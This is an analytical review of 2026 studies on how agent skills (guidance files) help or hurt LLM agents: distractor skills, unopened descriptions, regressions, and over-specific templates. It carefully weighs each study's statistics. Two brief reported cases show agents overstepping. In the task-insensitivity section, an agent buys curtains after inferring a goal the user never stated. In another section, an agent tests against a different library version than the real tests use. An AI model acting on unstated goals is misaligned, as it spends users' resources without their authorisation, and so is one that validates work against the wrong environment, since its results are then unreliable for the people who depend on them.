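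The study also found that distractors made models more likely both to choose the wrong quantities and to miscalculate with the right ones. Llama-3.2-1B, a small model, solved 36% of problems with distractors after training on clean problems and 78% after training on heavily distracting ones. It solved 82% of clean problems either way. Susceptibility to distraction therefore depends on a model's training, and results from these older models may not carry over to newer ones.

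### Three kinds of harm

A model reads every sentence of an arithmetic problem. With skills, it reads only the descriptions until it opens one, so irrelevant guidance can do harm in three different ways:

- **The right guidance stays closed.** The agent overlooks the skill it needs among the others and works without it.
- **The wrong guidance uses up effort.** The agent reads the supplier skill, perhaps tries a step or two, and then gives up on it. The result may still be correct, but it takes longer, and a run with a time limit may not finish.
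- **The agent follows the wrong guidance.** It enters the customer's invoice in the purchase ledger.

A pass rate does not show which of these cases occurred, but session logs usually do. The logs are less useful when a skill's description changes the agent's behaviour even though the agent never opens the skill.

### Searching 34,198 skills

In *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (April 2026), Liu, Ji and colleagues measured what happens when nobody selects the skills for the agent. They collected 34,198 public skills and ran 84 SkillsBench tasks three times in each condition. The table gives the results for Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code. "Tailored" skills are those SkillsBench supplies for each task.

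| What the agent received | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| Tailored skills, with an instruction to open them all | 55.4% |
| Tailored skills, to open or not as it chose | 51.2% |
| Tailored skills mixed with distractors | 43.5% |
| Skills it found by searching a collection that included the tailored ones | 40.1% |
| Skills it found by searching a collection without the tailored ones | 38.4% |
| No skills | 35.4% |

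The agent lost almost 12 points between the first row and the third, although the right skills were available throughout. When it could choose which skills to open, it opened all the tailored ones in 49% of runs, and in 31% once there were distractors. The researchers kept the total to five skills, but they found the distractors by searching for the task, so many were presumably on its topic.

Searching caused a further loss because the agent didn't always find the tailored skills. On average, its top five results included 65.5% of them. The small remaining advantage in the fifth row partly reflects how closely the tailored skills fit their tasks. Liu, Ji and colleagues point out that the three skills for the flood task together come close to a complete solution.

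Opening more skills does not necessarily raise an agent's pass rate. Kimi K2.5, in a harness called Terminus-2, opened at least one skill in 86% of runs when it could choose, compared with 62% for Claude. Yet Kimi passed 38.9% of attempts when it could choose and 38.5% when told to open everything. The instruction did help Qwen3.5-397B, in Qwen-Code, which passed 41.2% of attempts with it and 31.6% without it.

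### Were the weaker models misled?

When the collection lacked the tailored skills, Kimi passed 19.8% of attempts, compared with 21.8% when it had no skills. Qwen passed 19.7%, compared with 20.5%. Liu, Ji and colleagues conclude that irrelevant skills can mislead weaker models, while stronger ones are better at ignoring them. However, the drops are only 2.0 and 0.8 percentage points, and they report no error bars.

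Each pass rate comes from 84 × 3 = 252 runs, so Kimi's fall is about five passes and Qwen's about two. If the runs are independent, the standard error of the difference between two pass rates near *p*, each from *n* runs, is

√(2*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*) = √(2 × 0.21 × 0.79 ÷ 252) ≈ 0.036

The standard error is 3.6 points, so chance alone would often produce a difference as large as Kimi's fall, and even a 7-point difference would be only borderline evidence of an effect. Both conditions used the same tasks, which makes the comparison somewhat more precise than the standard error formula assumes. But even if this halved the standard error, Kimi's fall would only slightly exceed it.

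The same applies to Claude's 3-point rise, which has a standard error of about 4.3 points. The experiment therefore doesn't show that irrelevant skills hurt the weaker models or that they affected Claude less, though it is too small to rule out either. Claude opened at least one skill in 16% of runs in this condition, compared with 38% for Kimi and 55% for Qwen, but each model ran in a different harness, which may explain part of the gap.

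### Rewriting skills for the task

Liu, Ji and colleagues also let each agent rewrite the skills it had found. The agent, which could not see the checker, read the skills, attempted the task, judged which parts had helped, and wrote new skills for a later attempt.

| Skills | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | Qwen3.5-397B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **SkillsBench, tailored skills in the collection** | | | |
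| As found | 40.1% | 33.5% | 26.7% |
| Rewritten | 48.2% | 26.7% | 30.8% |
| **SkillsBench, tailored skills removed** | | | |
| As found | 38.4% | 19.8% | 19.7% |
| Rewritten | 37.9% | 23.1% | 21.5% |
| **Terminal-Bench 2.0** | | | |
| No skills | 57.7% | 46.6% | 44.7% |
| As found | 61.4% | 50.6% | 44.2% |
| Rewritten | 65.5% | 56.2% | 49.1% |

Rewriting skills raised the pass rate in seven of nine comparisons. One Terminal-Bench task involved splitting a neural network's computation across several processors. Claude found two partly useful skills but opened only one, and its solution failed. With a rewritten skill that combined material from both, its solution passed.

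The rewriting agent also got a practice attempt at the task, so the gains may not all come from better skills. The study did not test agents that practised and took notes without any skills to start from. The middle rows offer some indirect evidence. Agents practised there too, but Claude gained nothing and the other two gained only 3.3 and 1.8 points. GPT-5.4 rated the skills found in that condition as covering less of what the tasks required. Liu, Ji and colleagues infer that rewriting amplifies useful material but cannot create it. Kimi's fall from 33.5% to 26.7% shows that rewriting can also lower scores when the material is good.

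Improving each skill in advance, without knowing the task, took less compute. It raised Claude's score from 40.1% to 42.0% when the collection included the tailored skills, but lowered it from 38.4% to 37.4% when it didn't. Qwen's results were similarly uneven.

### A thousand irrelevant descriptions

Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Lost in Implicit Routing*, isolated the problem of skills that agents don't open. They installed the right skills for 82 SkillsBench tasks and added up to 1,000 others, sampled from a public marketplace without regard to the task. GLM-5, Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.5 ran every task three times in each condition. Recall here means the share of the right skills that the agent opened.

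| Irrelevant skills added | Recall | Runs with no skill opened | Tasks solved in at least one of three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.6% | 9.3% | 51.6% |
| 10 | 68.2% | 12.7% | 54.3% |
| 100 | 53.3% | 27.3% | 49.4% |
| 1,000 | 27.4% | 51.6% | 38.6% |

The agents rarely opened a wrong skill instead. In a slightly larger set of tasks, they did so in 7.2% of runs with 1,000 irrelevant skills, and less often with fewer. *Skill or Skip?* (2026) found the same with a model trained to decide whether a skill was worth using. Skills added for unrelated purposes, such as music streaming, accounted for at most 2% of its skill calls.

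The agents' success rates fell later than their recall because they could solve some tasks unaided. On a subset of 37 tasks, Claude Opus 4.6's recall fell from 81.3% to 30.9%, but the share of tasks it solved fell only from 64.9% to 62.2%. Recall also fell for Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, to 43.0% and 49.3%.

When the three main models only had to choose skills from the full list, they still selected 73.9% of the right ones. Giving an agent only the skills chosen this way, five at most, brought the share of tasks solved back up from 38.6% to 51.6%.

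Newer models may overlook fewer skills, but the harness also affects how often a model opens the relevant one. In the *Skill-Use* tests (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.5 opened the relevant skill in about 97% of runs in both Claude Code and Codex, while GLM-5.1 opened it in 32% of runs in Claude Code and 71% in Codex. These tests did not vary the number of irrelevant skills.

### Interference or length?

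A thousand skill descriptions add roughly 36,000 tokens to the context, and the added length alone might make an agent overlook things. To test this, Liu, Chen and Zhang replaced the names, descriptions and file locations of the irrelevant skills with placeholders of about the same length and left the right skills readable.

Recall was 73.5% with no extra skills and 18.6% with the extra skills' original text. Replacing that text with placeholders of the same length raised recall to 63.9%, recovering about 45 of the 55 lost points. This suggests that the content of the descriptions, rather than their length, caused most of the drop. Hiding only the descriptions worked about as well (63.3%), while hiding only the names gave 43.7%.

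The test covered ten tasks and three models, and the versions that hid a single field had only one run per task and model. The result rules out the number of tokens as the main cause. But rows of identical placeholders are easier to skip than ordinary prose, so the test doesn't show whether unrelated prose, such as a thousand short news items, would interfere as much as skill descriptions do.

Liu, Chen and Zhang suggest that descriptions interfere because each one works as an instruction to open a skill if a certain situation arises, and the agent has to keep track of a thousand of them while doing something else. Consistent with this, telling the agent to consider skills before starting raised recall to only 44.6%. In one such run, GLM-5 planned to open three skills for a cruise-control task, opened one and failed. The researchers acknowledge that their account is an interpretation of the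 agents' behaviour.

Length alone can still reduce accuracy. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) inserted up to 30,000 tokens of blank space between the facts of a problem and the question. Llama 3.1 8B became 48 points less accurate at adding three numbers from a list. Its accuracy fell by a similar amount even when the software blocked it from attending to the filler. The larger commercial models were generally more robust, and GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 made no mistakes on the same additions.

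Du and colleagues counted correct answers, while the placeholder test counted opened skills and did not report how many tasks the agents solved. Length may therefore have little to do with why agents leave skills unopened, but still make the rest of their work less accurate.

### When the wrong skill is already open

Agents seldom open the wrong skill by themselves, so the clearest evidence of its effect comes from an experiment that put skills directly into the prompt. In *EconSkills*, Quan and Liu (2026) gave GPT-5 mini 360 questions to answer from official websites, such as the euro exchange rate on a certain date. Each of their 50 skills was distilled from a successful run on one question. On 100 new questions of the same types, the matching skill raised success from 41.0% to 49.3%.

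For 210 of the questions, the collection had no skill made for that type of question. The agent received the closest skill, with a note that it was optional, might be outdated, and should be ignored if it did not fit. The agent answered 24 of these questions correctly, compared with 35 without the skill (p = 0.043). This is only moderate evidence of harm, because the agent tried each question once and the researchers made several such comparisons. With five randomly chosen skills, the agent answered 26 correctly, so there is no sign that the closest skill did more harm than random ones.

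In some runs, a roughly relevant skill kept the agent on the wrong page after it had stopped making progress. In others, the agent reached a suitable page but read the wrong figure, such as a share's closing price instead of its adjusted closing price. Even when a skill leads to the right page, the agent may still have to work out which of several similar numbers answers the question.

Putting the full text of all 50 skills in the prompt cut the success rate on the 360 questions from 28.1% to 11.4%. Failure to open the right skill cannot explain the drop, because every skill was already in the prompt. The remaining explanations are that the agent wasted effort, that it followed wrong guidance, or that the prompt was too long, and the experiment does not separate them.

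## How guidance breaks tasks the agent could already do

A skill that suits the task can still make an agent fail where it would have succeeded without help. Pass rates seldom show this, because a skill usually fixes more tasks than it breaks. In *The Regression Tax*, Tank and Nama (2026) counted both for office work and found that skills broke about six tasks for every ten they fixed.

### Ten gains and two regressions

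One of the agents in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code, which answered 94 questions about US public finances. It got 68 right without skills and 76 with them, so its pass rate rose from 72.3% to 80.9%. It had ten gains (wrong at baseline, right with skills) and two regressions (the reverse), so the rise was

(10 − 2) ÷ 94 = 8.5 percentage points

The same agent tried two other sets of skills. One fixed 11 questions and broke 4 that the agent had answered correctly before, for a net rise of 7.4 points. The other fixed 12, the most of any set, but broke 7, so the net rise was only 5.3 points.

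Model updates can cause the same problem, when a new version gets questions wrong that the old one got right. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) divides the number of these lost answers by the total number of answers, while *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) divides it by the number the old version got right. For the skill set with seven regressions, these rates are 7.4% (7 of 94) and 10.3% (7 of 68). The second rate is more relevant to someone who already relies on the agent for those 68 questions.

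### 5,832 runs on office work

Tank and Nama tested MiniMax M2.7 in the open-source harness OpenCode, GPT-5.4 mini in Codex, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code. They used 94 finance questions from *OfficeQA Pro* (2026), a benchmark built on almost a century of US Treasury bulletins, and 392 tasks from SpreadsheetBench, where the agent has to edit a workbook to solve a real problem from an Excel forum. Each agent attempted every task once without skills and once with each of three skill sets, for a total of 5,832 runs (486 tasks × 4 conditions × 3 agents).

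The skills addressed errors that recurred when each agent ran without skills. Three skill-writing tools, made by Anthropic, OpenAI, and Tank and Nama themselves, produced sets of 3 to 23 skills from the same list of errors. The agents then repeated the benchmarks on which they had made those errors, which should favour gains. The last three columns of the table show gains, then regressions, for each tool's skills.

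| Benchmark and model | Baseline | Anthropic's tool | OpenAI's tool | Tank and Nama's tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OfficeQA Pro, MiniMax M2.7 | 51.1% | 14 / 13 | 16 / 12 | 15 / 6 |
| OfficeQA Pro, GPT-5.4 mini | 54.3% | 17 / 15 | 11 / 9 | 16 / 13 |
| OfficeQA Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.3% | 10 / 2 | 12 / 7 | 11 / 4 |
| SpreadsheetBench, MiniMax M2.7 | 63.3% | 62 / 35 | 45 / 41 | 48 / 39 |
| SpreadsheetBench, GPT-5.4 mini | 65.8% | 30 / 23 | 30 / 27 | 28 / 23 |
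| SpreadsheetBench, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.2% | 59 / 16 | 63 / 20 | 66 / 19 |

The 18 conditions had 553 gains and 324 regressions in total, so regressions cancelled 59% of the gains. Every condition had some regressions. Across all the runs with skills, gains added 12.6 points to the pass rate and regressions took away 7.4, for a net rise of 5.2.

To test whether a skill set made a real difference, Tank and Nama looked only at the tasks whose outcome changed. If the skills had no effect, each change would be equally likely to be a gain or a regression. Twelve changes would then split 10 to 2 or more unevenly only 3.9% of the time, so Claude's first result on OfficeQA Pro looks significant by itself. But in 18 comparisons, at least one such result would probably occur by chance.

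Only three conditions remained significant after correction for the number of tests. All three used Claude Sonnet 4.6 on SpreadsheetBench, where the skills raised the pass rate by 11 to 12 points. These results are not independent, because all three skill sets were compared with the same baseline run.

### How many of the changes were chance?

Each agent attempted each task only once per condition, so some tasks changed outcome by luck. Suppose an agent passes a certain task 80% of the time, with or without skills. It has a 16% chance (0.8 × 0.2) of passing at baseline and then failing with skills, and the same chance of the reverse. Luck therefore adds about equally to gains and regressions. This tends to cancel out of the net change, but it makes regressions look larger relative to gains.

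For example, if luck had produced 200 of the regressions and 200 of the gains, the skills would have caused 353 gains and 124 regressions. Regressions would then have cancelled 35% of the gains instead of 59%. Running each agent twice without skills would have shown how often outcomes change by chance, but Tank and Nama did not do this.

Other studies suggest that such changes are common. *ComponentBench* (2026) ran GPT-5 mini twice on 278 computer-use tasks under identical conditions. The pass rate was 52.5% both times, yet 17.3% of the tasks passed in one run and failed in the other. In the skills study, between 13% and 15% of GPT-5.4 mini's spreadsheet tasks changed outcome. Chance could easily have caused most of those changes, although the comparison doesn't prove it because the tasks and models differ. Chance is a much less likely explanation for Claude's spreadsheet results, where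 gains outnumbered regressions by at least three to one.

Pass rates also vary between identical runs. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran several agents ten times each on 500 programming tasks. The gap between an agent's best and worst runs was 2.2 to 6.0 points. In ten of the 18 conditions in the table, skills changed the pass rate by less than 5 points.

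Newer models may be more consistent. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), GPT-6 Astra received the same score in all five runs on 48 of 50 computer-use tasks. With an agent this consistent, even a single regression would be fairly good evidence against a skill.

*Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?* (Huang, 2026) tested skills written by Gemini 2.5 Pro on 56 data-science tasks and nine model configurations, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro itself. The models, all now old, answered in a single reply, without tools. The study ran each combination of task and model three times and took the majority result to reduce the role of luck. With the full versions of the skills, 19 of the 504 combinations went from fail to pass and 23 went from pass to fail. The pass rate barely moved, from 68.3% to 67.5%, although 42 outcomes changed.

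### Where the 81 finance regressions came from

Tank and Nama divide an office task into reading the right inputs, applying a method to them, and checking the output. For each regression on OfficeQA Pro, they compared the agent's logs with those from its successful baseline run to find where the input or the output first went wrong. They also recorded whether the agent had opened a skill.

| Cause | MiniMax M2.7 | GPT-5.4 mini | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | All |
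|---|---|---|---|---|
| An opened skill changed which input the agent read | 23 | 34 | 2 | 59 (73%) |
| A description changed the answer, with no skill opened | 5 | 0 | 9 | 14 (17%) |
| An opened skill affected both the input and the output check | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 (4%) |
| Other | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 (6%) |

One author assigned all the labels, and nobody else coded the same runs to check them. Each label is also an interpretation of a single run, so the author could have assigned a cause to a regression that happened by chance.

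The 243 spreadsheet regressions were harder to explain. Tank and Nama attributed 70 (29%) to descriptions the agent had not opened and 32 (13%) to grading errors. In another 46 (19%), the agent had opened a skill, but Tank and Nama did not identify which stage failed. They did not assign a cause to the remaining 95 (39%).

### A correct subtraction of the wrong number

One task was to find the difference between US public-works spending in 1934 and 1946, in millions of dollars, using revised figures from the Second World War era. Without skills, MiniMax M2.7 read 549 for 1934 and 407 for 1946, and correctly answered 142. With the skills from Anthropic's tool, it opened two, one on finding figures and one on arithmetic. It then read 949 instead of 549 for 1934, and subtracted correctly to get the wrong answer, 542.

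Tank and Nama call this grounding displacement, where grounding means reading the right inputs. The agent follows a procedure for finding figures instead of its own reading of the question, then works normally from a wrong number. In this case, they conclude that the skill sent the agent to the wrong figure. However, 549 and 949 differ by one digit, and the bulletins from before 1996 are scans, so the agent may have misread the page. Repeating the question with and without the skills would help distinguish the two explanations.

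Skills can also correct a misreading. On another question, about the maturity dates of government debt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the same wrong answer, −1.182, without skills and with two of the skill sets. With the skills from Anthropic's tool, it used the right table and definition and reached the correct answer, −1.063.

### A missing check on the answer

A procedure can also lead an agent to skip a check of its result that it would otherwise have made. Tank and Nama call this verification displacement. Their example is a question about the absolute percentage change in a Treasury fund's assets over three months of 2022. The agent gave the correct answer, 4.815, without skills and −4.816 with them. The magnitude is close enough to pass, but an absolute change cannot be negative. Rechecking the answer against the question would have exposed the mistake.

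The evidence for this mechanism is thin. Tank and Nama themselves classify the example under input reading, and none of the 81 finance regressions was purely a failure to check the output. The three mixed cases include a question that asked for an average growth rate and two other figures. In one run, the agent got those two right but used the wrong source for the growth rate, answering 2.87 instead of 2.81.

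Tank and Nama also point to 663 failed spreadsheet runs with skills where the agent had left a formula in the graded cells. They recalculated the formulas with a more capable spreadsheet program. In 226 runs, the formula was correct, but the original grading software could not evaluate it. In 396, the formula gave a wrong value, and in the other 41, the more capable program could not evaluate it.

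One task was to list the entries that begin with "PK". At baseline, GPT-5.4 mini wrote a formula with common lookup functions and passed. With skills, it wrote an equally correct formula that used the AGGREGATE function. The grading software could not run that formula, so it treated all nine cells as empty and recorded a regression.

The 226 corrected grades were for answers that were already right, so they show that the benchmark needed a better checker. They are not evidence that skills stopped agents from checking their work or that a checklist would have helped those agents. The 396 wrong values may have come from a poor method as easily as from a missing check. Tank and Nama report corrected pass rates only for the runs with skills, so those rates cannot fairly be compared with the uncorrected baseline.

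### A description that changes the answer

Skill descriptions stay in the context, so they can affect an agent that never opens a skill. Tank and Nama call this skill-description osmosis. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to calculate a moving average of the customs-duty rate for 1939 to 1941. Without skills, it correctly answered 37.708%. With each of the three skill sets installed, it answered 38.757%, even though it never opened a skill. Some of the descriptions mentioned "revised" figures, which is appropriate when a question asks for revised data but may have misled the agent here.

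MiniMax M2.7 made a similar mistake on a spreadsheet task that asked for "the number of the last day" in a range of dates. The last date was 10 January 2024, and without skills the agent wrote 10. With each skill set installed but unopened, it wrote 45301, the serial number Excel uses to store that date. One description covered number and integer formats, and in all three runs the agent reasoned about the cell as a number-format problem.

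The same wrong answer under three skill sets looks like strong evidence, but all three comparisons rely on a single baseline run. If an agent passes a question one time in four regardless of skills, the chance that it passes at baseline and then fails three times is

0.25 × 0.75³ ≈ 10.5%

This pattern would therefore appear by chance fairly often among hundreds of tasks. An agent can also repeat the same wrong number because it keeps making the same natural misreading. These two cases are more convincing because the mistakes match the descriptions, but the researchers looked for that match after seeing the results.

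Skill descriptions were associated with more gains than regressions when the agent didn't open the skill. On SpreadsheetBench, MiniMax opened a skill on only 5% to 14% of tasks. Its three skill sets still produced 45 to 62 gains each, and the agent had opened no skill in 84% to 93% of those gains. Tank and Nama compare these gains, and those of GPT-5.4 mini, with 70 regressions from descriptions and conclude that the descriptions helped far more often than they hurt.

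That comparison favours the descriptions, because Tank and Nama applied a stricter standard to regressions than to gains. They blamed a description for a regression only if the same task also failed under other skill sets or the change matched the description's wording. They counted every gain in which the agent opened no skill, without requiring such evidence.

GPT-5.4 mini's spreadsheet runs allow a fairer comparison because the model read a skill on at most 1% of those tasks, so nearly all the changes in its results came from the skill descriptions or luck. It had 88 gains and 73 regressions across the three skill sets, a net rise of 1.3 points. The descriptions may have helped slightly, but a difference this small could also be luck.

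### Why so many errors began with the inputs

The finance questions are difficult mostly because the right figures are hard to find. The Treasury bulletins run to 89,000 pages and contain more than 26 million numbers. Later issues often revise figures from earlier ones, so an agent can find several plausible values for the same year. Once it has the right values, the remaining work is often just a subtraction or an average. Tank and Nama argue that skills mostly describe this easy part, while the agent needs more help choosing the right table, edition and definition.

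The questions that no skill set fixed support this. Depending on the model, the agent failed between 13 and 24 of the 94 questions both at baseline and with each of the three skill sets. In almost all of these runs, it still returned a number. One question asked for a Treasury figure from the third quarter of 1982, and the correct answer was 261. The agent averaged three monthly amounts outstanding and returned about 67,200. Tank and Nama count this failure as an input error, though averaging those amounts is arguably also the wrong method.

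The same weakness appears in benchmarks that don't test skills. In *FinRetrieval* (2026), the best setup, which used a Claude Opus model, made 46 errors on financial lookups. It queried the wrong period in 29 of them and chose the wrong data series in 9. The agents understood the questions, but their search tool's conventions were undocumented. In *OfficePrism* (2026), the best agent, which used Kimi K3, failed 101 of 420 office tasks. Nearly three quarters of the causes of its wrong answers were wrong, extra or missing items, and only 4% were formatting problems.

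These tasks all require the agent to look something up, so they leave less room for errors of method. On the flood task in SkillsBench, by contrast, the agents lacked the right method. Guidance about method can also cause regressions. In one of Huang's tasks, the model had to fill in missing ages with the median, but the skill recommended copying the previous value. The model had passed with a shorter version of the skill that lacked this advice, but it failed when it followed the longer one.

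How often an agent opens skills also affects the shares in the table. GPT-5.4 mini read a skill on at least 99% of the finance questions, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 opened one on 34% to 45%, so an opened skill could cause regressions far more often for GPT-5.4 mini. The categories also overlap. When the customs-duty descriptions apparently led Claude to a revised figure, the error was also in reading the input, but Tank and Nama count it under descriptions because no skill was open. The true share of input errors may therefore be higher than 73%.

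### Testing descriptions separately

Tank and Nama recommend comparing an agent's performance with no skills, with skill descriptions only, and with descriptions plus skills it can open. The difference between the first two conditions would measure the effect of the descriptions, and the difference between the last two would measure the effect of letting the agent open the skills.

Suppose the pass rate were 60% without skills, 64% with only their descriptions, and 61% with access to the full skills. An ordinary test would compare only 60% with 61%, so the skills would appear to do almost nothing. The three-way test would show that the descriptions added 4 points and that access to the full skills then took away 3. The skills' author should then rewrite the procedures and leave the descriptions alone. If the descriptions were lowering the pass rate instead, a filter that only stops the agent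 from opening harmful skills would not help, because the descriptions would still be in the context.

Each condition would need several runs per task. If Claude kept answering 37.708% to the customs question without skills and 38.757% with only the descriptions, that would be strong evidence that the descriptions changed its answer. If both answers appeared in both conditions about equally often, the original regression was probably due to chance. One practical difficulty is that an agent that sees a description may waste steps trying to open a skill that isn't there.

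SkillBuffBench, which Dong and colleagues are now running, tests newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, three times per condition. No condition gives agents only the skill descriptions. The logs record which skills each agent opened, so researchers could compare runs in which the agent opened no skills with runs in which it had none available. But agents may leave skills closed mainly on tasks they find easy, in which case the comparison would provide little evidence about other tasks.

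## Over-specific guidance: defaults and examples taken as requirements

Guidance is over-specific when it fits the topic of a task but fixes a detail that the task sets differently, such as a file path, an output format, a software package or the number of checks. A skill's author has to put some path in an example, and any path will be wrong for some users. If an agent copies that path instead of substituting the user's, it is treating an illustration as a requirement, even though the author didn't mark it as mandatory.

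One task in *SWE-Skills-Bench* asked for four automation files in a folder named `ci/`. Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code put them there and passed all 16 checks without a skill, but failed 14 when given a skill containing templates for such files. The first line of the closest template gives its location as `.github/workflows/`, where GitHub looks for a project's own automation, so the template is right for most projects. The agent wrote the new files to `.github/workflows/ci/` and changed a reference inside them to match the wrong folder. The same thing happened on two of the skill's nine other tasks. Over all ten tasks, Haiku scored 22.8 points lower with the skill, while the other three combinations of model and harness lost nothing on average.

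### What caused 125 failures

Dong and colleagues collected failures of this kind in August 2026. They ran Claude Opus 4.6 in the OpenCode harness on tasks from SkillsBench and SWE-Skills-Bench. For each task they had the benchmark's own skill and up to five public skills with similar descriptions, and the agent could choose whether to open the one it was given. They paired failed runs with passing runs of the same task, under a different skill or none, and got 315 candidates. They then discarded duplicates, unclear cases and cases where the tests seemed stricter than the task, which left 125.

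| Cause of the failure | Cases |
|---|---|
| The agent built a required element wrongly | 46 |
| The agent left out a required element | 36 |
| The agent put the result in the wrong place | 24 |
| The agent changed its software environment, so its own checks no longer matched the real tests | 8 |
| The skill relied on software that did not work in the task's environment | 5 |
| The procedure was too long to finish | 4 |
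| The skill should not have applied to the task | 2 |

The agent used a skill that was wrong for the job in only 2 of the 125 cases. In 86 cases, shown in the first, second and sixth rows, the skill was on topic but the agent got a required part of the work wrong, left it out or ran out of time.

In one of the 46 cases, the agent had to calculate a country's net exports as a percentage of GDP. With the skill, it calculated

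(exports − imports) ÷ GDP

With exports of 300, imports of 250 and a GDP of 2,000, the first agent's calculation gives 0.025. The run that passed also multiplied by 100, which gives 2.5. The first agent subtracted and divided correctly, but all its values were 100 times too small. Plain ratios are a sensible default in many spreadsheets, because the program can display 0.025 as 2.5%, but this task asked for percentages. Dong and colleagues print both calculations but not the line in the skill that led to the plain ratio, so readers cannot check that it did.

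The link is clearer in one of the 36 omissions. The task was to write a demonstration program that finds relevant passages in a set of documents and passes them to a language model to answer a question. The task explicitly required that the user be able to set the passages' length, their overlap, the number retrieved, and the language model's parameters. The skill's example had settings for the first three but none for the model. The agent's program also had only those three settings, so it failed the test for model parameters. In the run that passed, the configuration included a model name.

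An agent's own tests may not reveal such mistakes. One task was to add a file to openpyxl, a Python library for Excel files. The agent found that the old copy in the repository did not run, so it installed a modern version elsewhere and tested its work against that, but the real tests used the repository's copy. The run that passed had instead repaired one outdated line in the repository.

### Passing at more than twice the cost

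Dong and colleagues also compared pairs of runs that both passed. They counted an efficiency loss if the run with the skill used more tokens and more time than the other run, and at least one of the two more than doubled. They found 182 such losses. In 114 of them, the skill had led the agent to do extra work:

- 67 involved repeated or excessive testing and checking.
- 30 involved a heavier method than the task needed.
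- 17 involved too much exploration before the agent started.

Another 22 came from installing or repairing software that the skill relied on. The remaining 46 came from longer text, nearly always the body of the skill. Because the model rereads the context at every step, a 5,000-token body adds 200,000 tokens to a 40-step run.

A checklist is over-specific when it sets the same number of checks for every task. The paper's sample skill ends with an instruction to run the full test suite and fix all failures before stopping. That instruction suits a change to shared code better than a small edit.

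These counts do not show that the checks were wasteful overall, because a pair qualified only if both runs passed. That rule excluded every task on which an extra check turned a failure into a pass. A team that dropped its checklists because of the 67 cases might lose more from new mistakes than it saved in tokens.

A slow method can also use up all the available time. *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes an exam-scheduling task from SkillsBench that allowed any method, including quick approximate ones. The skills recommended trying integer programming first, an exact technique that can take very long. DeepSeek-V4-Flash in Codex passed all three runs without the skills, but with them it kept trying to make integer programming work and timed out in all three. GPT-5.5 passed all three runs with the same skills in the same harness.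 In one of those runs, the system stopped the solver, and the agent treated the recommendation as optional and switched to an approximate method.

### Could the failures be bad luck?

Each outcome in Dong and colleagues' study comes from a single run, so some of the 125 failures may have had nothing to do with the skill. Comparisons between skills are especially vulnerable to this. Suppose an agent passes a task 80% of the time whichever of six skills it has. The chance that six runs include at least one failure and at least one pass is

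1 − 0.8⁶ − 0.2⁶ ≈ 74%

On about three quarters of such tasks, the method would find a failure to investigate even though no skill had any effect. The researchers tried to filter out chance failures by inspecting every case and agreeing on its cause as a group. But they knew which run had failed, and someone who searches a long skill for an explanation will often find one. They gave GPT-5.5 the same evidence, and it chose the same cause in 111 of the 125 cases, so the labels are fairly consistent. This agreement is not evidence that the skills caused the failures, because the researchers had told the model that they did.

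Only 38 of the 125 failures were compared with a passing run without a skill. The other 87 were compared with a run that used a different skill. When a failure appeared in both comparisons, the researchers kept the one without a skill, so in most of the 87 cases the agent had presumably failed without a skill. In those cases, the skill did worse than an alternative but did not make the agent fail a task it could already do.

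The ranking of causes depends on the type of comparison. Wrong, missing or unfinished elements account for 69 of the 87 comparisons between two skills (79%), but only 17 of the 38 comparisons between a skill and no skill (45%). Nearly all of the other 21 involved results in the wrong place or problems with the software environment. Paths and installed software therefore matter more to how skills break working agents than the overall table suggests.

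Dong and colleagues selected failures and did not count gains, so their percentages show each cause's share of those failures, not how often failures occur. SWE-Skills-Bench has a full set of pairs comparing results with and without skills, and the average share of checks passed barely changed, from 76.6% without skills to 76.9% with them. Of the 3,920 pairs, 118 lost at least 50 points with the skill and 122 gained at least 50, roughly the balance that chance alone would produce.

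In 39 of the 118 large losses, the run with the skill had a missing or misplaced file, and the run without it never did. This comparison is skewed because a pair could only be a large loss if the run without the skill had done well. A fairer test would count how many of the 122 large gains had a misplaced file in the run without the skill. The misplaced automation files are better evidence, because the same model made the same mistake on three tasks and the wrong folder matched the one in the template.

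### Acting without a task

Models can choose a plausible next step without using the task description, which may be why an agent copies a path from an example when the task names a different one. In *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) took 400 moments from the middle of recorded runs in three simulated environments (a household, a science laboratory and an online shop). They replaced the task description with "xxxx" and left everything else in place, including the earlier actions and the list of available actions. The prompt told the model that it could ask the user a question instead of acting. The table shows how often each model acted anyway.

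| Model | Household | Laboratory | Shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 81.3% | 36.7% | 94.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 72.8% | 41.9% | 96.0% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 88.0% | 92.3% | 92.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 91.5% | 91.8% | 99.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 98.5% | 91.6% | 92.1% |

The models acted more often when the context suggested a concrete next step. For example, an agent that has picked up a phone and walked to a closed safe will probably open the safe. In household situations of this kind, GPT-5.6-Sol acted in 99.7% of its responses, compared with 28.9% when it still had to choose an object or a destination.

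Some models detected that the task was missing and continued anyway. For example, Qwen3.5-Plus had earlier selected grey on a page selling curtains. It noted that the user's goal was not stated, inferred from its own click that grey must have been a requirement, and bought the curtains.

Acting was not always a mistake, since opening a safe does little harm and may reveal what the task was. The experiment also included no skills, and the cues came from the agent's own history and surroundings. The experiment makes it more plausible that a close-fitting template could displace the task, but does not test this directly.

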